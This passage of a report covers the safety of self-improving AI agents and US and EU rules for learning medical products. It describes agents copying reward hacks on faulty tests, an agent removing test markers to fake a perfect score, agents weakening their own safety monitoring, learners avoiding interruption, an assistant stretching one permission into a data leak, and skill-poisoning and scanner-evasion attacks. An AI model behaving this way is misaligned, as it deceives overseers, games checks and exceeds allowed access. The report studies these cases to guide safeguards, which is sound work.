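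The evidence that the habit of cheating lasts is weaker. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem but vanished on the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating therefore spread easily while agents could see an example, but ordinary notes carried little of it forward. A memory that stored the cheating code itself might carry more, but Vaid leaves that question open.

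Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for all Anthropic models. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These results depend less on a language model's judgment than most others in this area. Language models read the code to confirm each cheat, but a cheat also had to pass a test that correct code fails, which a computer can check. But the tasks were narrow, since each was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

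### A safe shortcut that became unsafe

An agent's conduct can also get worse because the world has changed since it learned. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly edit programs that check whether a user has permission before acting. The edits were mainly meant to make the programs cheaper to run, and each had to pass a full set of safety tests.

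One natural way to save work is to remember the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's own access record changes. This was safe under the original rules. After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced permissions that depended on another person, who could withdraw them without changing the user's record.

Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now acted without permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to fail to do permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. So did the original program, because it still checked every time. After the researchers added the new rule to the tests, ordinary editing soon repaired the unsafe programs.

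## Medical and EU rules for products that keep learning

Regulators approve one version of a learning product, but the product changes as it learns, and soon a hospital is using a version that no regulator has examined. In the last experiment, the rules around the permission programs changed instead, and programs that had passed every safety test became unsafe.

The United States and the European Union have both settled on a compromise in which the maker describes changes in advance and has them assessed together with the product. An approval that covered anything the product might turn into would mean little. But if every change needed a new approval, makers would probably stop their products from learning, and known mistakes would stay in use for longer.

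### The exception in US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. To get approval for a high-risk device, the maker must supply clinical evidence. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and need only clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. After approval or clearance, the maker normally has to file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

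In December 2022 Congress created an exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA may clear a plan of future changes along with the device, and a parallel provision covers approved devices. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, so a maker can't market a poor device by promising to improve it later.

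Under the U.S. Code, a maker seeking clearance for a new device must also compare it with the version of the earlier device (the predicate) that the FDA examined, not a version later changed under a plan. Otherwise, each new device could differ slightly from an unexamined predecessor, and after several rounds the comparison would have little connection to anything the FDA had reviewed.

### The three parts of a plan

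The details are in non-binding guidance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the current edition (2025) keeps them.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often updates will happen, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt to local patients.

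The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the pass marks, which the maker sets in advance. The test data must stay separate from the training data, and the maker compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a change fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

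The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, since two harmless changes may be harmful together.

In the notation of the update loop, the FDA authorises the update rule f and its tests along with the first version of θ, so later versions of θ need no separate authorisation. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new authorisation.

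### Permitted changes and automatic updates

Most permitted changes involve retraining the model on new data of the same kind to improve its accuracy, making the device work with other scanners or computers, or, under some plans, tuning it for a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. The device must keep its intended use, and in general it must still be for the same conditions and patients.

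If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", the terms US law uses for products that companies may not sell. The agency could then seize the device or seek a court order.

The guidance covers both manual updates and automatic ones, which software installs without a person's decision. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but that they add complexity. It suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. When the 2024 edition came out, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not adapt in use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan under the current guidance is not blanket permission for autonomous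 learning.

### One X-ray program, retrained twice

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube looks misplaced, the program moves the image up the radiologist's queue. The maker plans to retrain the program so that it catches more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA gives letters instead of percentages, so suppose the original program catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90%, with the whole margin of error above 85%. The maker retrains the model and tests it on 200 previously unused X-rays of misplaced tubes. If it catches 182, or 91%, the margin of error runs from about 86% to 94%. The new version passes if it also meets the plan's other requirements, such as limits on false alarms. The maker then updates the label, records the change and releases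 the new version without asking the FDA. If the model catches only 176, or 88%, it misses the target and the old version stays in use.

The maker then uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs as accurately as the first model finds misplaced tubes. Radiologists might well want it, but the plan doesn't mention collapsed lungs, so the maker needs a new submission. The model's accuracy doesn't remove this requirement, because nobody has assessed what happens when the program misses a collapsed lung or how the extra alerts would affect the queue.

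The FDA's other examples show more ways of falling outside a plan:

| Device | Change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion program | works on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera requirements | no |
| Skin-lesion program | gives results directly to patients instead of to their doctors | yes |
| Ventilator adviser | retrained for a planned patient group, but checked against a different standard from the one in the plan | yes |
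| Intensive-care monitor | retrained to detect instability, and found to predict it in advance as well | yes, to add prediction to its approved uses |

Of these, the monitor is the closest to the systems in earlier sections, because retraining gave it an ability nobody had planned. In the FDA's example, the maker notices the ability and wants to advertise it, and the advertised use requires the submission. The example does not cover a maker that fails to notice the new ability.

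### Fibresolve, a device updated under its plan

Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. If any of these details is missing, the system uses version 1.

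The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 correctly identified three more patients with the disease and three more without it. These gains could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse.

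That margin is generous. With similar uncertainty, an update could still pass if the share of patients with the disease it identified fell by about five percentage points. A series of such updates could do real damage if the maker compared each one only with the last. As a second safeguard, Fibresolve's plan requires every version to meet the original device's minimum standards, which include identifying significantly more than 30% of patients with the disease. By a rough calculation, a five-point drop among these 83 patients would have failed that test.

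Reusing the same patients makes the comparison precise, but a series of updates can overfit to those 300 people, as with any fixed benchmark. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

Fibresolve shows that a plan can cover a substantial redesign as well as retraining. But people designed the new network and decided when to release it. Fibresolve did not learn from its own use, so it is not a self-evolving agent.

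### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for devices with predetermined change control plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the search found 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, and that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers as yet unidentified. Some makers may also not intend to make any changes that would need a submission.

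*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) found 34 radiology AI devices with change control plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, so use is growing. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. The makers may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but a hospital that relies on the public summary can't tell how anyone would notice the device getting worse.

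### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its product rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the product, either the provider or an outside body does the assessment.

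Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and put them in the technical documentation.

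This is close to the American plan but much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the changes. The paper also notes that the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification", so the maker of the X-ray program would have to judge the same retraining by two different standards.

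Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the X-ray program learns from radiologists' reports. Radiologists look hardest at the images it flags, so they are more likely to miss a misplaced tube in an image it didn't flag. The report then records the tube as correctly placed, and the program learns not to flag similar images. The maker could break this loop by having a second radiologist read a sample of unflagged images without knowing what the program had decided.

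Two further duties are meant to show what happens after sale. High-risk systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but that minimum may be too short to trace a slow decline in performance to its origin. Providers must also run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the high-risk system's life to check that it still complies.

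### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for providers of general-purpose models are already in force, but they don't determine when a learning product needs a new assessment. Medical devices remain subject to the Medical Device Regulation, under which outside assessors called notified bodies oversee changes to many devices. The EU's exemption for planned learning is therefore still untested, whereas the FDA has been authorising plans since 2023.

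### Whether the rules fit an agent that invents its methods

Both schemes ask the maker to describe changes beforehand, but the description need not cover the system's methods, which may be unpredictable. When the X-ray program retrains, nobody knows which weights will change or which image features it will come to rely on. The maker can still write a plan because the program's task stays the same and each new version gives the same kind of answer to the same kind of image. A version of AlphaGo Zero would fit such a plan too, despite its unpredictable openings, because it only places stones on a board.

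The fit is much worse for an agent that can change what it does. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself new tools, and no maker could have listed them all in advance. A plan could say that the agent may add any tool that improves its test score, but that is far less specific than the FDA recommends. It would also make safety depend almost entirely on the test, and agent 114 got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on. An agent that edits its own way of making changes, as hyperagents do, would alter the approved update rule, and that generally requires a new submission.

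The EU definition is more flexible, since an unplanned change is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or the intended purpose. An agent could invent a harmless method without triggering a new assessment. But the provider would still have to check whether the method was harmless, and an agent that writes notes after every task may change many times a day. The exemption for planned changes would cover almost any change if a provider could satisfy it with a sentence like "the agent will learn from its tasks", but it would hardly ever apply to such an agent if the provider had to list each lesson in advance.

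Choosing the right things to test matters as much as testing often. The coding agent that saved strategies from fixing bugs became much less likely to refuse requests for malicious code, and a test of its bug fixes would not have detected this. The FDA asks makers to check that an update preserves other specifications it might affect. That check would catch a fall in refusals if the maker had specified a refusal rate.

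Many of the agents described earlier also fall outside both schemes. A personal assistant that learns its user's habits is not a medical device, and the EU's provisions on continued learning apply only to high-risk systems.

### Arguments over advance plans

The case for advance plans depends on the changes being bounded and testable. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without such plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. A plan also makes the maker set the pass mark before seeing an update's results, which removes the temptation to lower it if they are disappointing. The approach is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans.

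The drawback is that the FDA does not intend to review again the adequacy of changes that followed an authorised plan, so it relies heavily on the maker's own testing and on problems being noticed in use. Some critics therefore want the FDA to have stronger powers to monitor devices after sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, others consider its existing powers sufficient, and Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal authority. Advance plans also favour improvements that a maker can foresee, so a useful discovery like the collapsed-lung detector has to wait for a full review. That delay is reasonable for a new medical use, but it would be hard to accept for an agent whose main advantage is finding things its makers didn't foresee.

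Generative AI, which produces text or images and underlies the language-model agents in this field, makes this difficulty more urgent. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess and monitor such devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A regulator could apply both measures without a list of future changes. But if a device learned to act more independently, someone would have to notice the change and rate the device again.

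The Congressional Research Service mentions a more radical suggestion, which is to regulate generative AI more like a health-care provider than a device. Doctors also learn from experience, and they don't need new approval after each patient. They work under a licence, and colleagues and professional bodies can step in if their practice gets worse. The comparison helps by shifting attention from predicting changes to supervising conduct. It is less apt when it comes to scale, because a doctor's bad habit mostly affects that doctor's own patients, while a bad update can reach every hospital that uses the software on the same day.

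## Checking and undoing a system's changes to itself

A company that supervises an agent's conduct, instead of approving its changes in advance, still has to notice a bad change and reverse it. The cases so far suggest five reasons why this is hard:

- A test result applies to one version. An agent can pass a safety test and then refuse far fewer harmful requests after ordinary work, as the bug-fixing agent did.
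- Nobody can list the methods that a learning system will find, so nobody can write a test for each one.
- The system may be able to alter its own score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 did when it removed the markers of faked tool use.
- Changes can outnumber reviewers. ReasoningBank saves up to three notes per task, so 200 tasks a day could produce 600 notes. At a minute each, one person would need ten hours to read them.
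- A bad lesson can survive its own deletion if the agent has already used it to write a rule, a tool or a training example.

### Four steps in an update

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, split the work of the update rule f into four steps:

1. Proposing: the agent turns the record of a task and the feedback on it into Δ, a set of candidate changes.
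2. Selecting: it picks a candidate δ from that set, guided by û, an estimate of how useful each one would be.
3. Authorising: a condition c determines whether the candidate may have the influence it would gain.
4. Committing: the system saves the change, narrows it, sets it aside for review or drops it.

Many agents have no separate third step. Agent Workflow Memory, for example, saves a workflow after a model judges that the task succeeded. That judgement is evidence that the workflow was useful once, but not that the user would allow the agent to repeat it in other settings.

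Chen and colleagues recommend applying the check c first and ranking only the candidate changes that pass, so that a change that fails c can't be accepted because of a high score. They add that passing c shows only that a change meets the conditions written into c, which may leave out things users care about.

### How a preference can become a leak

The steps can go wrong without an attacker or a false statement, as in this invented example. Maya, a sales manager, has an assistant agent that can read her files and send email. Lee, a contractor with an email address at another firm, will help her team until the end of June. One Friday in March, Maya tells the agent, "Send the weekly report to Lee." The agent sends it, and she is pleased.

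| Month | What happens | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| March | The agent saves a note: "Maya wants the weekly report sent to Lee." | Human approval. Maya could have added "until the end of June". |
| April | After several successful Fridays, the agent turns the note into a standing rule to email Lee the report every week. It leaves out the Friday when Maya told it to wait because the report contained unannounced prices. | A record of origin, showing a single request and one exception. A held-out test that asks the agent to send the report after Lee has left. |
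| May | A colleague adds customers' names and prices to the report. | A repeat of the tests, using the new report. |
| July | Lee has left, but the agent still emails the report to Lee's firm. | A check in the mail system, which the agent can't edit, that compares each recipient with a current list of staff and contractors. |
| August | Maya discovers the leak and deletes the March note. The rule made from it remains, and the report goes out again on Friday. | A rollback that also removes whatever the agent derived from the note. |

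If the agent's objective is to deliver reports on time, its score is perfect throughout, including in July. The rule also saves Maya a request every week. But she gave permission for one email, and the agent treated a run of successes as permission to send all later ones.

Chen and colleagues call the April change a promotion, because evidence from particular occasions takes on a more lasting or active role. They also separate permission to store something from permission to act on it. Maya might be happy for the agent to remember Lee's involvement so it can answer questions about who receives the report, without wanting it to send email based on that memory.

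A valid permission can lapse when circumstances change. The survey describes a formal model by Zhang and Zhang (2026) that limits both the most each permission can ever allow and the changes in circumstances through which it can remain valid. Maya's permission might allow one email a week to Lee, but only while Lee is on the project and the report keeps its present contents. The July email stays within the first limit but breaks the second. The model's guarantees depend on every action passing through a monitor that the agent can't tamper with, and no benchmark has yet tested the approach on deployed agents.

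### When a preference for useful changes adds risk

Chen and colleagues work out when a stronger preference for useful changes makes an agent riskier. They suppose that the agent picks each candidate with a probability proportional to

p(δ) × e^(βû(δ))

where p is the candidate's starting probability and β sets how strongly the agent favours usefulness. If r is a candidate's risk, then

dE[r]/dβ = Cov(r, û)

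The left side is how fast the expected risk rises with β. The right side is the covariance of risk and usefulness, which is positive when riskier candidates tend to be more useful.

Suppose Maya's agent is choosing between two rules that start out equally likely. "Draft the report and ask before sending" scores 0.6 for usefulness, and "send the report automatically" scores 0.9. With β at 0, the agent chooses automatic sending half the time. With β at 10, it does so about 95% of the time. If the scores were swapped and β stayed at 10, the agent would choose automatic sending only about 5% of the time.

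The formula shows that usefulness and safety need not conflict. A designer can change the sign of the covariance by changing what û counts, for instance by deducting points for emails that Maya would not have approved. However, the formula follows from the assumptions and doesn't show how real agents behave.

### Human approval

Approval works best when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, as Maya did with the end date of Lee's contract. It works less well when the reviewer sees a sentence that looks harmless and has to predict what effects it will have months later.

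Reviewers also need accurate information. In one set of attacks that Chen and colleagues describe, a scaffold rebuilt the text it showed to the model and presented an attacker's words as the user's instructions. Automatic reviewers identified the proposed action as high risk but approved it because the user seemed to have asked for it. A human reviewer who saw only the rebuilt text could make the same mistake.

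Strict permissions can block much ordinary work. When a system called AID-Guard required permissions that matched each action exactly and worked only once, the completion rate on 48 harmless tasks fell by 43.8 percentage points with a DeepSeek model and 35.4 points with a Qwen model. In a separate run, a looser permission that covered three calls of a given type let the two models complete 10 and 9 more tasks, respectively, than the strict kind, and none of 864 attack attempts had an unsafe effect. Asking people to approve a narrow class of actions may therefore be a better use of their time than asking them to approve every action.

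The same reasoning applies to updates. Maya can't read 600 notes a day, but few of them will become rules that send email, spend money or change files. A system that asks for approval only when a note is about to become such a rule would have asked her about Lee in April. It would still miss notes that influence the agent without becoming rules, such as the bug-fixing agent's notes.

### Hidden and held-out tests

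A held-out test uses cases that the system didn't learn from. A hidden test also withholds the cases, or the scoring method, from the system. Before committing a change, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their behavior, including whether the new version still refuses harmful requests and asks for confirmation.

An agent or attacker that can see how a check responds can search for a way past it. In 2018 William Saunders and colleagues found that a learning agent had discovered inputs that fooled a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. More recently, Chen and colleagues reported on attackers who split harmful procedures into three installable skills that each looked innocent. These skills got past six scanning programs 96.0% of the time on average. The attackers had used the scanners' responses to improve the skills, so the figure doesn't measure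 how well they would have done against a scanner they had never tried.

The three-part attack also shows a weakness in testing each change alone. A checker called ChainGuard checks how a new skill would work with those already installed. Giving it the full set of installed skills cut the attacks' success rate from 69.0% to 22.5%, and it still passed almost as many harmless workflows (99.5%, down from 99.7%). For an agent that adds a skill every day, testing the whole collection is more useful, but the test gets longer as the collection grows.

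Any test of reasonable size is likely to miss rare failures. If an update makes an agent act harmfully on one request in 1,000, a test of 100 typical requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. Engineers can improve the odds by choosing requests that are likely to cause trouble, but then they have to guess what the system has learned, which is difficult. A hidden test also becomes less hidden with use, because every time the system learns whether a change passed or failed, it gets a little information about what the test measures.

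### An evaluator the system cannot edit

As agent 114 showed, a system that can edit the evidence an evaluator reads can compromise the evaluator without editing it directly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring applied to them.

Chen and colleagues would let an agent see which tools it may use and how to stop or ask for help, but would keep the credentials for enforcing limits, the audit logs and the recovery records where it can't write to them. They don't think every control has to be hidden. An agent could know that the mail system checks recipients, for example, and still be unable to add one to the approved list.

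A fixed evaluator can keep making the same mistake. One that counts only delivered reports would approve the July email no matter how well engineers protected the evaluator. Letting the evaluator learn could correct such mistakes, but it makes scores harder to compare. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator along with its agent, so a rising score may mean that the agent improved or that the standard changed. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator revised using outputs it previously selected may reinforce its own blind spots. Engineers can reduce this problem by recording which version of the evaluator gave each score and by keeping one set of safety tests fixed.

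### Records of where a lesson came from

A provenance record lists who supplied a piece of information, when, and what the agent may do with it. The record for Maya's note might read "one request from Maya in March; may be used to answer questions but not to send email". The agent has to keep the record attached when it summarises the note or turns it into a rule.

The best measured result for this approach comes from AuthMem-Bench, which uses pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same statement and lead to the same later task, but the source permits the action in only one of them. In Chen and colleagues' setup, labels stating what each memory could authorise cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0% over 350 pairs. The success rate on authorised tasks was about the same without the labels (39.7%) as with them (40.0%). Describing the source in ordinary sentences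 reduced unauthorised actions but did not eliminate them, so a fixed label that the scaffold can check seems better than a sentence that the model has to interpret.

Records also stop an agent from counting the same evidence several times. If the agent successfully sent Lee the report on four Fridays because of one request, those four successes count as only one reason to send it again. In an experiment on poisoned skills, a check that required support from more than one group of sources blocked all 25 skills whose support came from a single group. The experimenters assumed the groups were already known, and attackers working together might imitate independent sources.

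Checking a finished rule does not replace checking the material it came from. In an attack called SkillJack, a safety detector caught 98.5% of poisoned task records but only 11.4% of the skills that an agent extracted from them. Checking only the source can also fail, because a summary can combine harmless fragments into a harmful instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the source and the result.

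### Repeated testing over time

An agent that passed its tests in April may fail them in May because it has learned something, or because someone has added prices to the report. Engineers can detect the first kind of change by asking successive versions the same set of questions. Chen and colleagues propose a measure called boundary drift:

BDₜ = d(b(A₀), b(Aₜ))

Here b lists the decisions an agent makes on a fixed set of safety questions, A₀ is the original agent, Aₜ is the agent at time t, and d is the distance between the two lists. The simplest distance is the number of decisions that changed. Suppose the original agent refuses 50 of 100 requests. A later version also refuses 50, but it accepts ten that the original refused and refuses ten that the original accepted. The refusal rate is the same, but the drift is 20. Someone still has to read the 20 cases to judge whether the agent got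 worse, because drift measures only how much it changed.

How often the system is tested also matters. The service agent that began giving refunds changed abruptly between two tests ten rounds apart, and a monthly test might not have caught the change until long after the refunds were paid. A fixed set of questions also can't detect the second kind of change, because the test would cover Lee's departure only if someone added a question about it.

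An agent can save an unsafe skill and not use it until later. SkillMisevo-Bench gave 21 combinations of agent and learning method a mix of harmful and harmless tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a fresh session. Testing only for harm in fresh sessions would have missed the unsafe skills saved by the other six.

### Rollback and what it leaves behind

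A full rollback restores a saved copy of the whole agent. If Maya restores the copy from before the March note, the rule disappears, but so does everything useful that the agent has learned since. She still can't unsend the emails. If a colleague's agent has copied the rule, that copy remains.

A targeted rollback removes one lesson and everything derived from it, which requires knowing what was derived. In the SkillJack experiment, 80.0% of the successful attacks that used an extracted skill still worked after the experimenters deleted the poisoned records from which the skill was extracted.

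Another experiment, EVOMAL, planted eight malicious skills in the libraries of coding agents, which imitated them when writing their own skills. After the experimenters removed the original eight, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax went back to normal at once. But in the fifth round, an agent running on Qwen3 was still writing and saving copies of the malicious pattern on 68% of tasks, and one running on Gemma 4 did so on 29.4%. Preventing the copying in the first place was much easier. Without a warning, the copying rate ranged from 20.3% to 41.8%, depending on the model. A warning that appeared when the agent read and rewrote a skill cut it to at most 1.8%.

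Derived material is even harder to find when it is stored in a model's weights. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves a way around a permission check as a skill. A model later trained on that agent's work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the skill would not change the model. They also cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text never mentions the trait, so searching the text would not reveal the connection.

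Removing unsafe skills can have a delayed downside. The SafeEvolve system narrows risky skills as the agent writes them and retires those that turn out badly. The table gives average percentages for two learning methods.

| Measure | Without SafeEvolve | With SafeEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe skills retrieved | 35.3 | 8.7 |
| Attacks that succeeded in a fresh session | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| Harmless tasks completed while learning | 58.4 | 58.0 |
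| Harmless tasks completed in a fresh session | 53.3 | 40.7 |

During learning, the protection seems to have almost no downside. But in fresh sessions, where the agent has to rely on what it saved, the protection lowers its completion rate on harmless tasks by about 13 points. Any claim that a safety measure has no downside should include results from fresh sessions.

Chen and colleagues find little evidence on repairing derived material. They compared 12 groups of safety evaluations, and none fully tested rollback or whether a deletion had removed an item's influence. Two groups partly tested rollback and two partly tested deletion. None tested whether a user could challenge what an agent had learned and get it corrected. The comparison covers selected studies, so it doesn't measure how common such tests are across the field, but the gap affects users directly. An ordinary user would try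 to delete a note, as Maya did in August, and would reasonably expect the deletion to work.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a repair test should let the agent resume learning. Suppose Maya deletes both the note and the rule, and the agent passes a test the same afternoon. Her sent-mail folder still contains months of Friday emails to Lee. If the agent learns from that folder, it may write the same rule again within weeks.

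### Learning from being stopped

People can also interrupt an agent while it is acting, but an agent that learns from experience may learn from the interruption too. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) explains that a learner may come to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling its off switch, if it loses reward whenever people interrupt it. In a 2016 paper, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford call an agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

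Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value Q of taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of what comes next:

Q-learning target: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa target: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken

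Here s′ is the next situation, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

The delivery robot can take the street, which is worth 8 points, or the footpath, which leads to a gate where carrying on is worth 12 and turning back is worth 0. On half its trips, the care home's staff press a button at the gate that makes the robot turn back. With γ at 1 and no reward before the gate, Q-learning values the footpath at 12, because carrying on is still the best action at the gate. Sarsa values the footpath at 6, the average of 12 and 0, so a robot using Sarsa switches to the street.

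If there is also a detour, worth 11, that passes the gate beyond the button's range, the Sarsa robot prefers it to both other routes, so it has learned to escape the button. The Q-learning robot has no reason to take the detour, because it still values the ordinary footpath at 12.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, provided it gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn what the actions are worth. They also proved that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The changed version calculates its target from the action the robot would have chosen by itself, instead of the one people forced on it. The proofs extend to an idealised learner too powerful for any computer to run, provided its surroundings are deterministic. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, described the paper as a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building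 agents that don't resist correction.

Safe interruptibility can also stop a robot from learning something its operators want it to learn. The staff press the button because residents are on the path, but the Q-learning robot learns nothing from this and comes back the next day. Without the detour, the Sarsa robot would have learned to stay away, as the staff wanted. Safe interruptibility suits an emergency stop, which should not affect later behaviour. If people want the robot to learn from being stopped, someone has to build that lesson into the reward, as with the penalty for each resident.

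The proofs don't cover language-model agents that keep notes. Like Sarsa, such an agent learns from what actually happened. If Maya stops it halfway through a task, it might save the advice "finish before the user checks in". A scaffold could leave interrupted tasks out of the memory, but the agent would then also lose the record of Maya's objection. Asking her why she stopped it, and saving only her answer, would preserve her objection without saving the advice.

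### Control and creativity

All these measures limit what a self-improving system can do, so they can also keep it from finding things nobody thought of, which is its main attraction. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman discussed this tension in a 2020 paper on open-ended search, in which a program keeps producing new designs instead of stopping at a solution. They asked whether people can control such a system's creativity productively and predictably. Designers would hardly need the system if they could predict everything it would produce, but without such predictions they may not know what to forbid.

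What the designers restrict determines how serious the tension is. A rule that kept only improvements would have blocked the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, whereas a rule against editing the scoring markers would have blocked agent 114 without affecting the useful tools. Restrictions on access and effects, such as who can receive Maya's email, usually leave the system many methods to choose from. The tension is worse when nobody can describe the harmful results in advance, because the designers then have to restrict whole kinds of change, including some good ones.

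Isolation does not remove the problem either. Chen and colleagues discuss a formal result that a society of agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation and also keep its safety unchanged. The result depends on its model's assumptions, and they treat it as a design constraint rather than a law about every real system. In practice, it is a reason to allow corrections from outside.

Clune and the other developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine respond to this worry by arguing that self-improvement can itself target safety. A system that searches for better coding tools could also search for better safeguards, and might find some that people would miss. Their experiment on faked tool use was a small attempt at this, and it produced a real remedy in agent 96 but also agent 114's evasion.

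Two newer systems apply the idea to guards, which are models that screen for harmful requests or actions. DARWIN evolves attacks on a guard and trains later versions of the guard on them. BraveGuard turns newly discovered threats into practice tasks for an agent that uses a computer, and trains the guard on the results. Both improved their guards on their own benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that these results don't show whether the training examples are safe to learn from. A guard that trains on bad examples could get worse with each update, so its updates need the same checks as updates to the agent it guards.
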